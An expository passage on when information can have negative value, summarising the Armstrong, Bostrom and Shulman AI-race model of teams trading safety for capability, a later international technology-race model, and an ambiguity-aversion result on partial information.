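Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give an AI example. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, is how much each team minds a rival's success, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as a disaster. With *n* teams and μ no greater than *e*, the probability of disaster is

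$$1-\frac{\mu}{en} \qquad\quad 1-\frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en-e+1)} \qquad\quad 1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$$

when, from left to right, the teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

For larger values of μ the formulas change, and information can have an even greater effect. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ equal to 2, the probability of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows its own capability and 42% if both know everything. A team that knows nothing has little to gain by cutting safety. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to stay in the race, and if two teams learn they are evenly matched, both cut it. A government that put the loss from a disaster at 100 would therefore value publishing the teams' capabilities at −42. This effect would not appear in a calculation that held the teams' behaviour fixed.

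In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. If each team already knows its own, learning its rivals' can increase the danger or, when enmity is low, reduce it. In a later model, from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to take risks. Whether publishing test results would help therefore depends on how close the race is, which a government may not know until it has the results.

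The other exception concerns a decision-maker working alone. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, show that information can have negative value for someone who dislikes not knowing the probabilities. Suppose a programme costs 1 and has exactly a 50% chance of yielding 3. A cautious funder would fund it, for an expected gain of 0.5. Now suppose she first sees the result of a test that is right with some unknown probability, anywhere from 0 to 1. Whatever the result, the programme's chance of success could now be anything. If she judges it by the worst case, she declines and forgoes the expected gain of 0.5.

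She could avoid this by committing to a plan before the test, as in Iskandar's version of the cautious rule, where free information never hurts. But people may not be able to stick to such a plan. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko cite a 2023 experiment in which most participants who disliked unknown probabilities behaved as if information had negative value.
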